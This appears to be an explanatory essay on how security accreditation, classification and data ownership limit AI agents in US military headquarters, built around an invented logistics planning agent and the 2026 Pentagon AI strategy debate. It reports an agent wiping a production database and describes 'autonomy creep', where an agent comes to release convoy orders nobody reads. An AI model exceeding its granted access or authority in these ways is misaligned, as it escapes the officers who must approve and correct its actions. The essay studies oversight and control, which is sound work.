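# Security accreditation, classification and data ownership as limits on AI agents in military headquarters

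## What an AI agent in a headquarters needs from military networks

Security accreditation, classification and data ownership control what software may run inside a military headquarters and what information it may use. Accreditation is the formal security approval a system needs before it may run on a military network. Classification grades information by its secrecy and keeps the grades on separate networks. Data ownership is the power of a service, command or agency to decide who may use the records it keeps. These controls are older than AI, but they have become more important because armed forces are bringing in AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out a task in several steps, using tools and other systems, without a person directing each step. An agent can do little staff work unless it can get onto the network and open the records there.

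Some people see the controls as a safeguard against machines taking over a military staff's decisions, while others expect them only to delay this. Most of the public evidence is American, and other armed forces may well set different limits.

The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, is going ahead with AI agents while the debate continues. In June 2026 it announced Agent Network, a set of agents that scan intelligence and operational systems for commanders. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an unnamed defence intelligence security official said many other offices were starting to deploy agents. The official welcomed the chance to let people build their own, but called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge.

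### What a staff does

An operational headquarters sits between the national capital and the units that fight. Its commander may be responsible for tens of thousands of people across a region and cannot read every report or write every instruction, so a staff does most of this work. Staff officers gather information, then develop and compare several alternative plans, called courses of action. Once the commander has chosen one, they draft and issue an order that tells particular units what to do. They then track whether the units carry it out and use that information in the next round of planning.

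Specialist sections divide this work. Boise State University's *Staff Positions* (2014) lists the US Army's numbering, in which 2 stands for intelligence, 3 for operations and training, 4 for logistics and 6 for signals (communications). Each section tends to keep its own records in its own systems. Joint headquarters, which command forces from more than one service, also divide their work by time horizon. Guidance from the Joint Chiefs of Staff separates current operations, future operations and future plans, and describes a "battle rhythm" that structures the headquarters' schedule. A fuel shortage might first appear in a logistics report, come up days later at a meeting on future operations, and finally lead to an order from the current operations desk.

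Reformers want agents mainly because headquarters staff spend so much effort handing information to one another. According to Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven't changed much since Napoleon* (2025), headquarters have grown to cope with the extra information from air, space and information warfare, and the added people now bring diminishing returns and need a great deal of coordination. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, go further and recommend smaller staffs built around AI. Their conclusion deserves somewhat less weight because the Pentagon's AI office supported the study and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, the contractor on Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that brings AI into military planning.

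In the Belfer Center's 2024 paper *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, two serving officers, Richard Farnell and Kira Coffey, proposed that agents predict shortfalls of fuel, supplies and munitions, help to build courses of action, and produce and send out all the lower-level orders that follow from a chosen plan. They expected automating the orders to save hundreds of working hours in every planning cycle, though they cited no trial for the figure.

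### How an agent differs from a chatbot

An AI agent in a headquarters needs its own login, or the use of somebody else's, because it works with systems directly. It starts from a goal, queries a system, processes the result, chooses the next step and repeats this until it has a product or runs out of options. When a staff officer uses a chatbot, the officer opens the sources, pastes in some text and carries the answer to wherever it is needed. The officer's own login and clearance govern every step, and the chatbot has no direct access to the sources or the orders.

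*Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), a Pentagon-sponsored survey, repeats three differences between agents and chatbots from an article about business use. Agents are for making decisions more than for creating content, they pursue a set objective instead of waiting for a prompt, and they can carry out sequences of activity, such as searching databases and triggering workflows. The service that produced the survey allows four hours of research per question, so the survey collects other people's definitions, which nobody has tested. The third difference causes the trouble on a military network, because searching databases and triggering workflows require connections to other systems. Without those connections, an agent is for practical purposes a chatbot, though it can still be quite useful.

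An official asked to approve an "agent" learns almost nothing from that label about what the software would read or change. *Lost in Definition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the definitions that leading technology and consulting firms publish. The firms agree that agents have some form of autonomy, but on little else. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey appears to include them.

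### The planning agent

In an invented example, a planning agent belongs to the logistics section of a joint headquarters with several brigades under it. The agent reads intelligence reports, unit readiness and fuel stocks, and drafts resupply orders. One night it reads in an intelligence report that an enemy strike has cut a bridge on the main supply road. A brigade beyond the bridge reports nearly all its vehicles running, so it is burning fuel quickly, and the depot that serves it holds two days' supply. The agent drafts an order that sends fuel trucks by a longer southern road before dawn. With the right permission, it could also file the order in the tasking system, which sends units their instructions.

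Even this modest job takes a surprising number of connections.

| What the agent needs | Access | Who would typically keep it | Use in the resupply order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's guidance and current orders | Read | Operations section | Which brigade has priority |
| Intelligence reports | Read | Intelligence section and outside agencies | Threats to roads and depots |
| Unit readiness reports | Read | Unit commanders, through their service's system | How many vehicles run, and so how much fuel they burn |
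| Fuel stocks | Read | Logistics section, service depots, sometimes an ally | What is available, and where |
| Trucks, drivers and routes | Read | Transport units and engineers | Whether a convoy can make the trip |
| Progress of earlier orders | Read | Operations section | Whether the last convoy arrived |
| Working notes and activity log | Write | The team that runs the agent | Results between steps, and a trail for people to check |
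| Drafts folder | Write | Logistics section | Where an officer finds the proposed order |
| Tasking system | Write | Operations section | Where the order reaches the units |

Some rows cover several systems. The Pentagon's Defense Readiness Reporting System, for example, combines what commanders submit and includes separate systems for the individual services because their reporting requirements differ, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A planning agent might get the combined readiness picture through one connection, but it could need one connection per service for details such as which fuel trucks are in the workshop.

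Military networks may also lack some of the data an agent needs. John Herrman, a retired colonel who planned operations for the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, describes one case in Small Wars Journal's *Decision Dominance in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025). In January 2022, with a Russian invasion of Ukraine looming, the corps needed a Polish airfield to receive evacuees and large transport aircraft. The planners expected US European Command to have runway specifications and fuel capacity on hand for a long-standing ally, but it did not. They spent most of a day searching scattered sources, then weeks sending people to look at the sites.

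Herrman, who co-founded a company that sells planning agents, concludes that an agent could have supplied the answer in seconds. The story supports the smaller claim that an agent might well have shortened the day of searching. With the same access as the planners, it would have met the same gap at European Command, and a search cannot replace a site visit if nobody has recorded the facts. The case is better evidence that the "read" rows matter than that the software is fast.

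### Who can refuse

The planning agent first needs security approval. In the United States this is an authorization to operate (ATO), a decision that a system's security risk is acceptable and that it may run. A named authorizing official either signs it and accepts the risk or refuses. For an agent, the risk comes from its connections as much as from the model. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, pointed Defense One to a company whose agent wiped a live production database. Such an accident requires write access as well as a mistake by the agent. One old remedy is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. Friar and Payne list it among the requirements for deploying agents safely, along with strong authentication and a full record of each session. For the planning agent, the rule might allow access to every "read" row and the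 drafts folder but not to the tasking system.

Classification comes next, because the agent's sources are unlikely to be on one network. Fuel stocks may be on an unclassified network, readiness reports on a secret one, and the report about the bridge on a still more restricted one. The Pentagon similarly grades its cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. An agent on the unclassified network cannot simply read data on the secret one. An agent on the secret network cannot freely send the order to a trucking unit on the unclassified one, because its draft may contain secret information. Either movement requires a cross-domain transfer, a controlled passage of data between networks of different classification. The power to refuse is split between the authority that classified a report, which sets its level, and the officials responsible for the networks, who decide whether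 a transfer between them may take place. The agent's operators cannot lower a report's classification for their own convenience.

An agent also needs permission from the data owners. Even with an ATO and access to the right network, it cannot read fuel records if the service or agency that keeps them has not agreed to share them. Each owner decides for its own data, and an unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal. A commander can order the headquarters' own sections to open their files but usually has no such power over another service's depot, let alone an ally's. The closed records are a data silo, meaning data that other organisations cannot find, reach or interpret for technical, legal or institutional reasons.

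The word "interpret" matters in that definition because systems can exchange data and still interpret it differently. Herrman describes a rocket artillery battalion in the 2017 campaign against Islamic State whose rockets from one area were landing five to ten metres off. The fire-control software gave target elevation as height above an ellipsoid, a mathematical model of the earth's shape, while the launcher worked from mean sea level. The data moved freely between the two systems. Nobody had complained, and the unit found the error only when it began to assess every strike. The planning agent could make the same kind of mistake with two services' figures for "fuel on hand" if only one of them counts the fuel already loaded on trucks.

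### Access and authority

Everything so far concerns access, meaning which systems and data an agent can read from and which it can change or send to. An agent's authority is different: it is what the agent's output sets in motion without a separate human decision. CSIS covers authority separately in its proposed classification of agents, asking what the system can start by itself and what needs human approval.

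An agent's access can be much wider or much narrower than its authority. Suppose the planning agent can write to the tasking system, but an officer must release every order it files. It has wide access and almost no authority. Now suppose it can write only to the drafts folder, but a tired clerk copies each draft into the tasking system without reading it. A human formally makes every decision, but in practice the agent's drafts determine where the trucks go. A writer in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, warns of something close to this: a staff that automates too much of its analysis can explain its conclusions only by saying that it pasted in a model's text, which breaks the chain of accountability. The writer argues from experience of staff work and does not show how often this happens.

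Autonomy creep is the gradual growth of an agent's authority without any explicit decision to grant it. The planning agent, for example, might start by drafting orders that a captain reads, corrects and files. The corrections become rare. After some weeks the short-staffed night desk falls into the habit of sending drafts out after half an hour unless someone objects, so a convoy can be sent without anyone approving the order. Later someone asks for the agent to be connected to the tasking system to spare the desk the retyping, and the agent begins filing its own orders. Each change has a sensible local reason, but nobody asks the commander whether software should order convoys onto a road. CSIS describes a similar hypothetical case in which a headquarters adopts a simple planning assistant and later discovers that it has changed the planning cycle, reduced debate, and left unclear whether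 officers or the system bear responsibility for a bad decision.

The three controls affect some of these steps much more than others. When the night desk stopped waiting for a captain's approval, the agent needed no new access, because a clerk's account was used for sending. So no authorizing official, network authority or data owner had any reason to hear of the change. The last step did require new write access to the tasking system, and someone with the power to refuse had to agree to it. But the request was about retyping, and if the system does not distinguish between saving an order and releasing it, permission to save orders also lets the agent release them.

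Limits on reading are even more awkward. If the planning agent cannot open the report about the bridge, it will draft an order that sends the convoy down the main road, and by the second stage that order goes out after half an hour like any other. The restriction makes the agent's orders worse but leaves its authority unchanged. It is therefore unclear whether limits on what an agent can read and write also limit what it can set in motion.

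## Three views of what these frictions do

The public argument over accreditation, classification boundaries and data owners' permissions is mostly about speed. All three slow the arrival of AI agents in a headquarters. Some lawyers and officers value this friction as a safeguard. The Pentagon's leaders see it as a delay that could get people killed. A number of researchers, several with past careers in government or the military, think the controls are worth having but check the wrong things, and would rebuild them.

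### Friction as a safeguard

*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a 2026 paper from George Washington University's law school, makes the legal case for keeping the reviews. It criticises the AI strategy that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, signed on 9 January 2026, which lists ATOs and testing among the "blockers" to eliminate. The paper describes both as core oversight mechanisms and concludes that the Pentagon has turned governance from a baseline into a "negotiable exception".

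A baseline and a negotiable exception differ in who has to prove what. Under a baseline, the team behind the planning agent has to convince an authorizing official that the risk is acceptable, and the agent stays off the network until it does. Under a negotiable exception, everyone expects the agent to go ahead, and the official has to explain why a review is worth the delay. Evidence about a new agent is usually thin, so the starting presumption can decide whether it is approved, even when the facts are the same.

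Jessica Tillipman, a law professor at the same university, sees a similar reversal in contracts. The strategy requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use". Tillipman told Kirkland (2026), in *Professor*, that the government must then justify adding oversight, which affects audit rights, data rights and testing. Tillipman also noted that a new board may waive requirements not set by statute, but the strategy mentions no compensating controls (substitute protections). For instance, if the board excused the planning agent from part of its security review, a compensating control might be a daily inspection of the agent's log.

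Much of a review's value comes from the signature. An authorizing official whose name is on an ATO has a personal reason to ask awkward questions, and investigators know whom to ask if the agent later wipes a database. But the official accepts responsibility only for the security risk, not for the consequences of a bad convoy order.

Review also gives testers and the writers of doctrine (the official guidance on how forces fight) time to work. Tillipman contrasted the strategy's target of putting new models into service within 30 days with the years the Pentagon had spent developing ways to test systems throughout their lives. A case in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, suggests what can happen when equipment arrives before the guidance. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Yemen's Houthi militants, a warship's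 captain put off installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. Steckler, who heard the story in an interview, blames missing doctrine and training. Faster approval would not have helped, because the update was already available to the ship.

Some officers defend slowness in command itself. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, warns of workflows in which software determines which options a commander sees. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's recommendation too much weight against visible alternatives, because in the triage trap the alternatives never appear. If the planning agent offers only the southern road as a fuel route, the duty officer can approve or reject it but may never learn that a rail line was open. Training the officer to distrust the software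 would not add the rail line to the options shown.

Talbert would use friction at chosen points to keep "the right parts" of the process slow. Talbert argues that doctrine should require systems to show competing options and their own uncertainty. The person who finds a target should not also authorise the strike, an analyst should record a judgement before seeing the software's confidence score, and whoever approves a strike should first give a one-sentence reason. Talbert admits that these steps take time and staff, that units under pressure will find ways around them, and that some are impractical in missile defence.

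This is a good argument for friction, but it does not automatically apply to ATOs. Talbert wants a pause at the moment of decision, while an authorizing official normally finishes reviewing an agent before it starts work, so that review cannot slow down the night desk. Limits on what an agent can read could even worsen the triage trap, because an agent that cannot open the railway's records will never propose the rail line.

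Fewer writers defend data owners than defend reviewers. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, from early 2026, is unusual in counting data-sharing controls among the rules that would normally govern a new technology. It warns that hastily discarding such rules raises questions about performance, price and accountability.

### Friction as a dangerous delay

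Hegseth's strategy presents military AI as a race. Commercial models improve within months, so an armed force that takes years to approve them will fight with old software. The Department of War (2026) therefore tells its staff to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

The strategy also calls for the military to learn by using AI, with small teams putting it in users' hands, collecting feedback within days and sending out corrections faster than an enemy can adapt. By this reasoning, a long review before use mostly delays the experience that would expose an agent's faults. Hegseth wants officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Agent Network, the set of agents that the Pentagon announced in June, is one of seven "pace-setting projects" meant to prove the approach. It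 covers tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

Three days after signing the strategy, Hegseth made the case more bluntly in a speech in Texas. He said the Pentagon now treats barriers to data sharing, ATOs, testing and contracting as "operational risks", no longer as bureaucratic inconveniences (Department of War, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*). He called data hoarding a national security risk and warned that the Pentagon's slow development of technology could have fatal consequences.

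An operational risk is something a commander has to account for when planning, such as bad weather or a fuel shortage. The new label addresses authorizing officials' incentive to be too cautious. An official who approves a faulty agent is on record as responsible for the failure, but one who lets a request for a good agent sit for a year is not, even if a brigade runs out of fuel because its headquarters was still copying fuel figures between spreadsheets.

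Two wartime cases support the argument. Steckler recalls that US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles, and that hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of delays of several years. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system. Under threat, it has since cut this to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that the troops did not worry about equipment failing, because they simply stopped using whatever went wrong.

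Closed or outdated records can also lead to deaths. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) discuss a US strike on a school in Iran that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. They write that the evidence so far points to wider failures in the American targeting system, including old intelligence and disconnected databases, rather than a discrete error by an AI. If they are right, better access to data might have prevented the strike, but only if one of the databases held the correct information.

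Analysts outside the Pentagon share much of the diagnosis. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, argues that the Pentagon has historically failed at adopting technology, not inventing it. A commentary from the Hudson Institute, another think tank, blames thousands of internal rules and processes that no statute requires.

The weak point is Hegseth's comparison of risks, in which he asserts that slowness is the greater danger. The strategy requires measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but none of harmful errors, so the Pentagon could follow it for years without finding out whether he is right. Clearing barriers also has not guaranteed speed. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for initial demonstrations of the pace-setting projects.

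The historical cases also support both sides. Steckler discusses the vehicles alongside the M-16 rifle, which the US rushed to Vietnam and which often failed, and the untested body armour that the Army issued in the early 2000s. The B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and engine problems destroyed more B-29s than the enemy did. Whether delay or haste is deadlier depends largely on whether the equipment works, and an army needs testing to find that out. Ukraine's method suits cheap equipment that a unit can throw away. A unit can abandon the planning agent just as easily while the agent writes only to a drafts folder, but once it files its own orders, a fault may go unnoticed until a convoy is stuck at a broken bridge.

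People who fear that machines will take over headquarters may also say that the controls only cause delay, but they mean that agents would eventually gain authority even if every ATO and data owner stayed in place. Hegseth argues that the delay itself does too much harm. Someone could accept either claim without the other, and evidence that reviews take a long time does little to establish the first.

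### Useful controls aimed at the wrong thing

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, would remove some barriers and keep others. The Carnegie study sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, from technical problems to human oversight, and uses autonomous drones as its main case. Steckler would remove much of the bureaucratic, political and industrial resistance and asks the Pentagon to accept more risk there. Steckler would keep but modernize testing, evaluation and oversight, arguing that if the Pentagon lowers its standards for safety and effectiveness, either troops will refuse to use the equipment or it will endanger them and their missions.

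Under the recommendations, the Pentagon would set minimum standards for how mature a system is and how well it works with other systems, and demand the technical data to check them. It would also hire staff to attack its own autonomous systems as an enemy would, by poisoning their training data or fooling their sensors. Scrutiny would increase with the stakes, so field trials by ordinary users may be enough for a cheap tool with a narrow job. Steckler considers a clear and enforceable system of accountability the most important thing to preserve.

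Steckler also wants anonymous channels for reporting systems that fail. For about a decade the Army tried to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, but a former drone operator recalls that aviation units saw the Shadow as "just a liability". Officers who reported success did well, and Steckler's own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing. A poor planning agent could similarly stay in use if the captain who corrects its drafts every night has no safe way to report how bad they are.

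Drones are an imperfect guide to headquarters software. Steckler expects digital tools to be cheaper to test, and non-lethal ones to face much lighter oversight than weapons. The planning agent would probably count as non-lethal, even though its orders put drivers on dangerous roads, so it would face less of the friction that Steckler wants to keep.

Kane and Chaudhry address the ATO more directly. They call clearing barriers long overdue and "necessary, but insufficient", because the Pentagon cannot properly judge what now comes through. They point out that accreditation assesses whether a program would bring a cybersecurity risk to the network that hosts it. Capability evaluation examines whether the program does what its vendor claims, under what conditions, and how it fails. For example, a secure planning agent could still send fuel to the wrong brigade.

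Kane and Chaudhry would make accreditation faster and keep evaluation strict. A single authority to operate can take twelve to eighteen months, which suits software that rarely changes. AI models change every few months, so the version officials reviewed may be obsolete before they sign. In a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, none reported a timeline under six months, and reciprocity, the acceptance of another organisation's approval, often still meant repeating the whole review. Kane and Chaudhry propose provisional accreditation as the default for such models, with continuous monitoring in place of a single inspection. They would still require an independent capability evaluation.

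Maven, the Pentagon's AI-assisted targeting system, shows why they insist on this. In the latest public test results, from 2024, it identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. AI can change a lot in two years, so the gap may well have closed or reversed. But the Pentagon has since used Maven to pick targets in Iran on a very large scale, and Kane and Chaudhry find that the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether the gap has narrowed.

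Their main historical example is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and their operators had learned to trust the output. The example is imperfect support for the call for evaluation, because decades of testing the machine had evidently not been enough to prevent the shootdowns.

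Kane and Chaudhry also cite an investigation by +972 Magazine, parts of which the Israeli military disputes, into Lavender, an Israeli system that flags suspected militants in Gaza. According to the investigation, human reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. A reviewer working that fast formally makes the decision but has little chance to disagree. One of Kane and Chaudhry's proposals is to test operators and software together, to measure how closely people check the output at the speed of real operations. In the planning agent's headquarters, such an experiment could show whether the captain still reads the drafts, which inspecting the software would not show.

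Others would build the limits into the software. An essay from INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, argues that legal and policy constraints work better as part of a system's design, and that humans should influence the whole course of a decision rather than only a single approval point. The tasking system could, for example, hold a convoy order until an officer had opened it and compared two routes. This wouldn't force the officer to think, but it would stop orders from going out just because nobody had objected within half an hour.

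Plumb and Horowitz (2025), two former Pentagon officials, describe the choice between fast adoption and responsible use as a false dichotomy in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* They cite a programme to modernise military operations centres that produced a first usable version in eighteen months and spread worldwide six months later. Plumb used to run the office that led the programme, so the account is friendly, but it is one of the few examples from headquarters rather than weapons.

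Rebuilding the controls requires staff, and the Pentagon has been losing staff. In May 2025 it cut the office that oversees operational testing by roughly half, according to Kane and Chaudhry, or by nearly three quarters, according to Steckler. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made the reliability and control of AI one of its four pillars but did not assign the work to an office or fund it. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but by August all three deadlines had passed and none of the three existed. Kane and Chaudhry want a single leader with a budget to build the missing capacity within two years, and they want Congress to fund testing centres outside the Pentagon. *Governance as a “Blocker”* describes the same mismatch in procurement, where officials have gained new power to waive rules while the workforce needed to use it wisely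 is shrinking.

The order of the reforms matters because a faster ATO requires little more than a decision, while independent evaluation requires years of hiring and construction. If only the ATO gets faster, agents will reach headquarters sooner, but nobody will know much more about them. Someone who fully agrees with Kane and Chaudhry's diagnosis could sensibly want to keep the slow ATO until the evaluators are in place. However, a slow review mostly adds delay if there are no testers to use the time.

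### Whether armed forces would be slow anyway

How much these controls matter depends on how quickly armed forces would adopt agents without them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect institutions in general to slow adoption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they list "speed limits" between a new capability and its economic impact, including the need to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation. ATOs and reluctant data owners look like clear examples. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend their forecast to armed forces, whose "unique dynamics" they think require deeper analysis.

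In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that military incentives weaken the usual caution about new technology and sometimes reverse it. Doctors hesitate over a new tool partly because they could be liable if it harms a patient, and a company hesitates because failure would lose it money and damage its reputation. In war, even a small advantage may be worth having, so uncertainty about what AI can do becomes a reason to adopt it before the enemy does.

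Other people also bear the consequences of many of the mistakes. Taxpayers fund the projects that fail, and soldiers and civilians on the battlefield suffer from the errors of those that go ahead. Secrecy makes those errors hard for outsiders to discover. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing AI companies. Sullivan thinks no business would spread its bets this way. The January strategy then penalized hesitation by requiring a review of resources for military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

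Sullivan describes military AI as "in a full sprint", but the organisation in Steckler's study seems much slower. The US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. Replicator, a Pentagon programme that promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years, had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. Both accounts can be right because they are largely about different people. Leaders have strong reasons to want AI quickly, but the organisation below them still has to buy it, approve it, connect it and learn to use it.

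If that is correct, internal controls matter more in a headquarters than in a company. A hospital that abolished its own review of new software could still be sued by its patients. A military headquarters faces much less outside pressure of that kind, so an authorizing official or a data owner may be the only person with both the power to refuse an agent and a reason to do so. But these officials work for the leaders who want speed.

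### Four tests

A slow control may be a safeguard or a waste of time, and nobody can tell which from its slowness. Four questions are more useful for deciding.

One test of a limit is whether it examines the agent's authority at all. An official could check the planning agent's passwords, encryption and connections without asking who has to act before its orders move trucks. A capability evaluation could miss this too, because an agent may be accurate and still send orders that nobody has read. A limit passes only if it requires someone to trace the path from the agent's output to its effect, and to trace it again when the night desk changes its habits. Control over write access to the tasking system might pass in part, if the system has separate permissions for saving and releasing an order.

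A refusal also has to last. If an authorizing official turns the agent down and its sponsors get approval from another office a week later, the refusal has only caused a week's delay. According to the Department of War transcript of his speech, Hegseth gave officials a personal reason to give way by saying that anyone who wanted to block progress could work somewhere else. But not every refusal should be final, as the mine-resistant vehicles show. A reasonable standard is that whoever overrules the official should sign for the risk by name and explain what will protect the headquarters instead.

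A limit that works in peacetime may vanish in a war, when agents would handle the most serious decisions. Steckler expects a total war with an equal opponent to remove political obstacles early and speed up the bureaucracy. Testing would speed up too, though commanders would still demand some minimum of safety and reliability. It matters a great deal whether people relax a limit deliberately or it lapses without a decision. Talbert would deliberately relax the guardrails for missile defence but protect them for strikes that risk escalation. At the night desk, the captain's check disappeared because the desk was short of staff, and nobody chose to remove it.

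The final question is whether the limit changes what the headquarters fields, and the simplest way to find out is to compare the agent that went into review with the one that came out. If the logistics section asks for an agent that can file orders in the tasking system, and a year later gets one that can save drafts but not release them, the review was slow but also a safeguard. If the section gets exactly what it asked for a year late, it has lost the year unless testers or doctrine writers used the time, and the model may also be out of date. Review can even make an agent more dangerous, for example by removing its access to intelligence reports while leaving it able to file orders.

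## What security accreditation checks, and what it leaves out

The Pentagon approves software for its networks through a process called the Risk Management Framework. *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), a Department of Defense instruction, sets the rules for weapons, office software and every other system with a digital component. The Pentagon took the method from *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), a guideline for federal agencies from NIST, the US standards institute.

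The framework has seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. Most of the work falls to the system owner, the office responsible for building and running the system. For the planning agent, this might be a programme office that supplies software to logistics staffs. The authorizing official decides whether to authorize the system, but also makes several earlier decisions that influence its design.

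### From preparation to monitoring

During preparation, senior leaders assign roles and decide how much risk the organisation will tolerate. The system owner works with the data owners to list the kinds of information the agent will handle, and registers the system. The authorizing official sets the authorization boundary, which separates the system under review from the systems around it.

The system owner and the data owners categorise the system by judging how much harm would follow if its information leaked, if somebody altered it, or if it became unavailable. For the planning agent, harm might follow if the enemy learned a convoy's route, if fuel figures were false, or if a server failed on the night of the bridge strike. The authorizing official approves the rating.

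The rating determines the starting list of controls, which are safeguards such as encryption, passwords and activity logs. The system owner selects and adapts them, then writes a security plan and a strategy for monitoring the controls. After the authorizing official approves the plan, the system owner implements the controls and corrects the plan to match the finished system.

The authorizing official also chooses the assessor and decides how independent that person or team must be. The assessor tests whether the controls are in place and work as intended, and writes a security assessment report. The system owner fixes the weaknesses it can. The rest go into a "plan of action and milestones", which sets out how the owner will deal with them.

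The authorizing official receives the security plan, assessment report and plan of action, and completes the authorization package with a written decision. After approval, the system owner monitors the controls, reports changes and updates the package until the system is retired. In practice the steps overlap, and NIST notes that organisations do not always follow them in order.

### What the authorizing official can decide

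An authorizing official must be a government employee with relevant technical expertise, so a contractor cannot approve its own agent. Officials' annual performance reviews cover how well they manage and reduce cybersecurity risk, which gives them a career reason to be cautious.

The official can grant an ATO, grant one with conditions, or refuse. The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which applies the framework to AI, prescribes conditional approval for systems with skipped steps or missing evidence. A condition could also limit what an agent does. For example, the official might let the planning agent read fuel data and save drafts as long as it has no connection to the tasking system. The logistics section would get most of what it wanted, and a person would still have to file every order.

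The official can also grant an interim authorization to test. Under the U.S. Army's *Amplifying Guidance for an Interim Authorization to Test* (2024), it lasts at most eighteen months and covers only tests that need live data or a real operational setting. During such a test, the planning agent could draft orders from actual fuel figures, but the headquarters could not send trucks based on those orders. The Army issued the guidance partly because unclear rules had delayed these authorizations.

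Approval is slow. Courtney (2026) writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that ATOs in the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer. Kane and Chaudhry give a much longer figure of twelve to eighteen months, which is still consistent with Courtney's "or longer".

Reciprocity should spare a second headquarters most of the wait for authorization. The first organisation shares its authorization package, and the second's official relies on that evidence instead of ordering new tests. For AI, the Department of Defense guide tells the receiving organisation to check that the evidence fits its own use. If one headquarters has approval for a planning agent that only saves drafts, and another wants the same software to file orders, the code scans carry over. But nobody has yet examined what the agent might do to the tasking system, so it is sensible to repeat some of the assessment.

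Other repetition is harder to defend. Courtney, a US Navy officer, imagines the Navy taking an Air Force program that predicts faults in aircraft engines and adapting it for ships' turbines. The Navy's performance testers would not have to look at the Air Force's results. Courtney describes a similar problem with security approval inside the Army, where an ATO on the office network does not automatically extend to the field, so each setting needs its own assessment. It is reasonable to reassess a tablet, which an enemy can capture more easily than a server in Virginia, but reassessing identical code is mostly a waste of time.

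### The agent's boundary, account and log

The boundary matters more for an agent than for most software, because an agent depends on its connections to other systems. A narrow boundary around the planning agent would include its server, its model and its working notes. The fuel database and the tasking system would be outside it and would probably have their own authorizing officials. The Department of Defense guide requires an interconnection security agreement for any AI system that interacts with systems outside its boundary. The agreement must describe in detail the interaction and the authorities for it, partly so that network defenders do not mistake the AI's activity for an attack.

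Such an agreement is probably the best existing place to write down what the planning agent may initiate. It could specify that the agent may save orders in the tasking system but not release them. Anyone who later wanted the agent to release orders would then have to change the agreement, which would bring the change to someone's attention. Recording only "write access" would be much less useful.

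The guide treats the model inside the agent as a component, so the model goes through a lighter procedure called Assess Only and does not need its own ATO. A team collects evidence on where the model came from, how it performed in tests and what the security scans found, then adds this evidence to the package for the servers and software that host the model. The authorizing official then approves the system as a whole.

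The planning agent also needs an account. It could have a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, or it could use the login of whoever is on duty. The guide recommends limiting who can access the systems on which teams develop models, and which types of transaction each account can carry out. The same rule, known as least privilege, makes sense in a headquarters.

If the planning agent has its own account, with permission only to save drafts, it cannot release an order even by mistake. The log might show that the agent saved a draft at 02:10 and a clerk released it at 02:40. If the agent uses the clerk's login instead, it gets all the clerk's permissions, and the log records both actions as the clerk's.

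Someone could use a good log to detect autonomy creep by comparing when an officer opened each draft with when the order went out. The comparison might show that on most nights nobody had opened the draft. Security staff usually look for other things. The guide calls for monitoring to detect departures from a system's expected behaviour, floods of junk data and hostile queries. Such monitoring could miss an agent that files an unread order every half hour, because that may be its expected behaviour. An authorizing official can also accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system at all, if the justification is documented.

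### When the agent changes

Adding a new model to a system that already has an ATO typically requires no new authorization, according to the Department of Defense guide. Security staff scan the model and judge whether it adds unacceptable risk. The authorizing official makes the final decision on whether the change requires a new authorization.

Courtney argues that the ATO process is too slow for Hegseth's 30-day target for new models. That is true of a new system, but a new model on an approved system might well meet the target.

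The lighter procedure makes sense for security but is riskier for the night desk. The captain stopped reading drafts closely because the old model rarely made mistakes. A new model may make fewer mistakes but different ones, such as misreading a certain kind of road report, and a scan for malicious code would not find them. The guide states that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. Kane and Chaudhry's distinction between accreditation and capability evaluation therefore matches the Pentagon's rules fairly closely.

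A new tool gets more scrutiny if it connects to something outside the boundary, because the connection needs another agreement. For a tool inside the boundary, such as a route calculator on the agent's own server, the scrutiny depends largely on whether the authorizing official thinks the risk has changed. The table applies these rules to the planning agent.

| Change at the headquarters | Likely security review | Effect on the agent's authority |
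|---|---|---|
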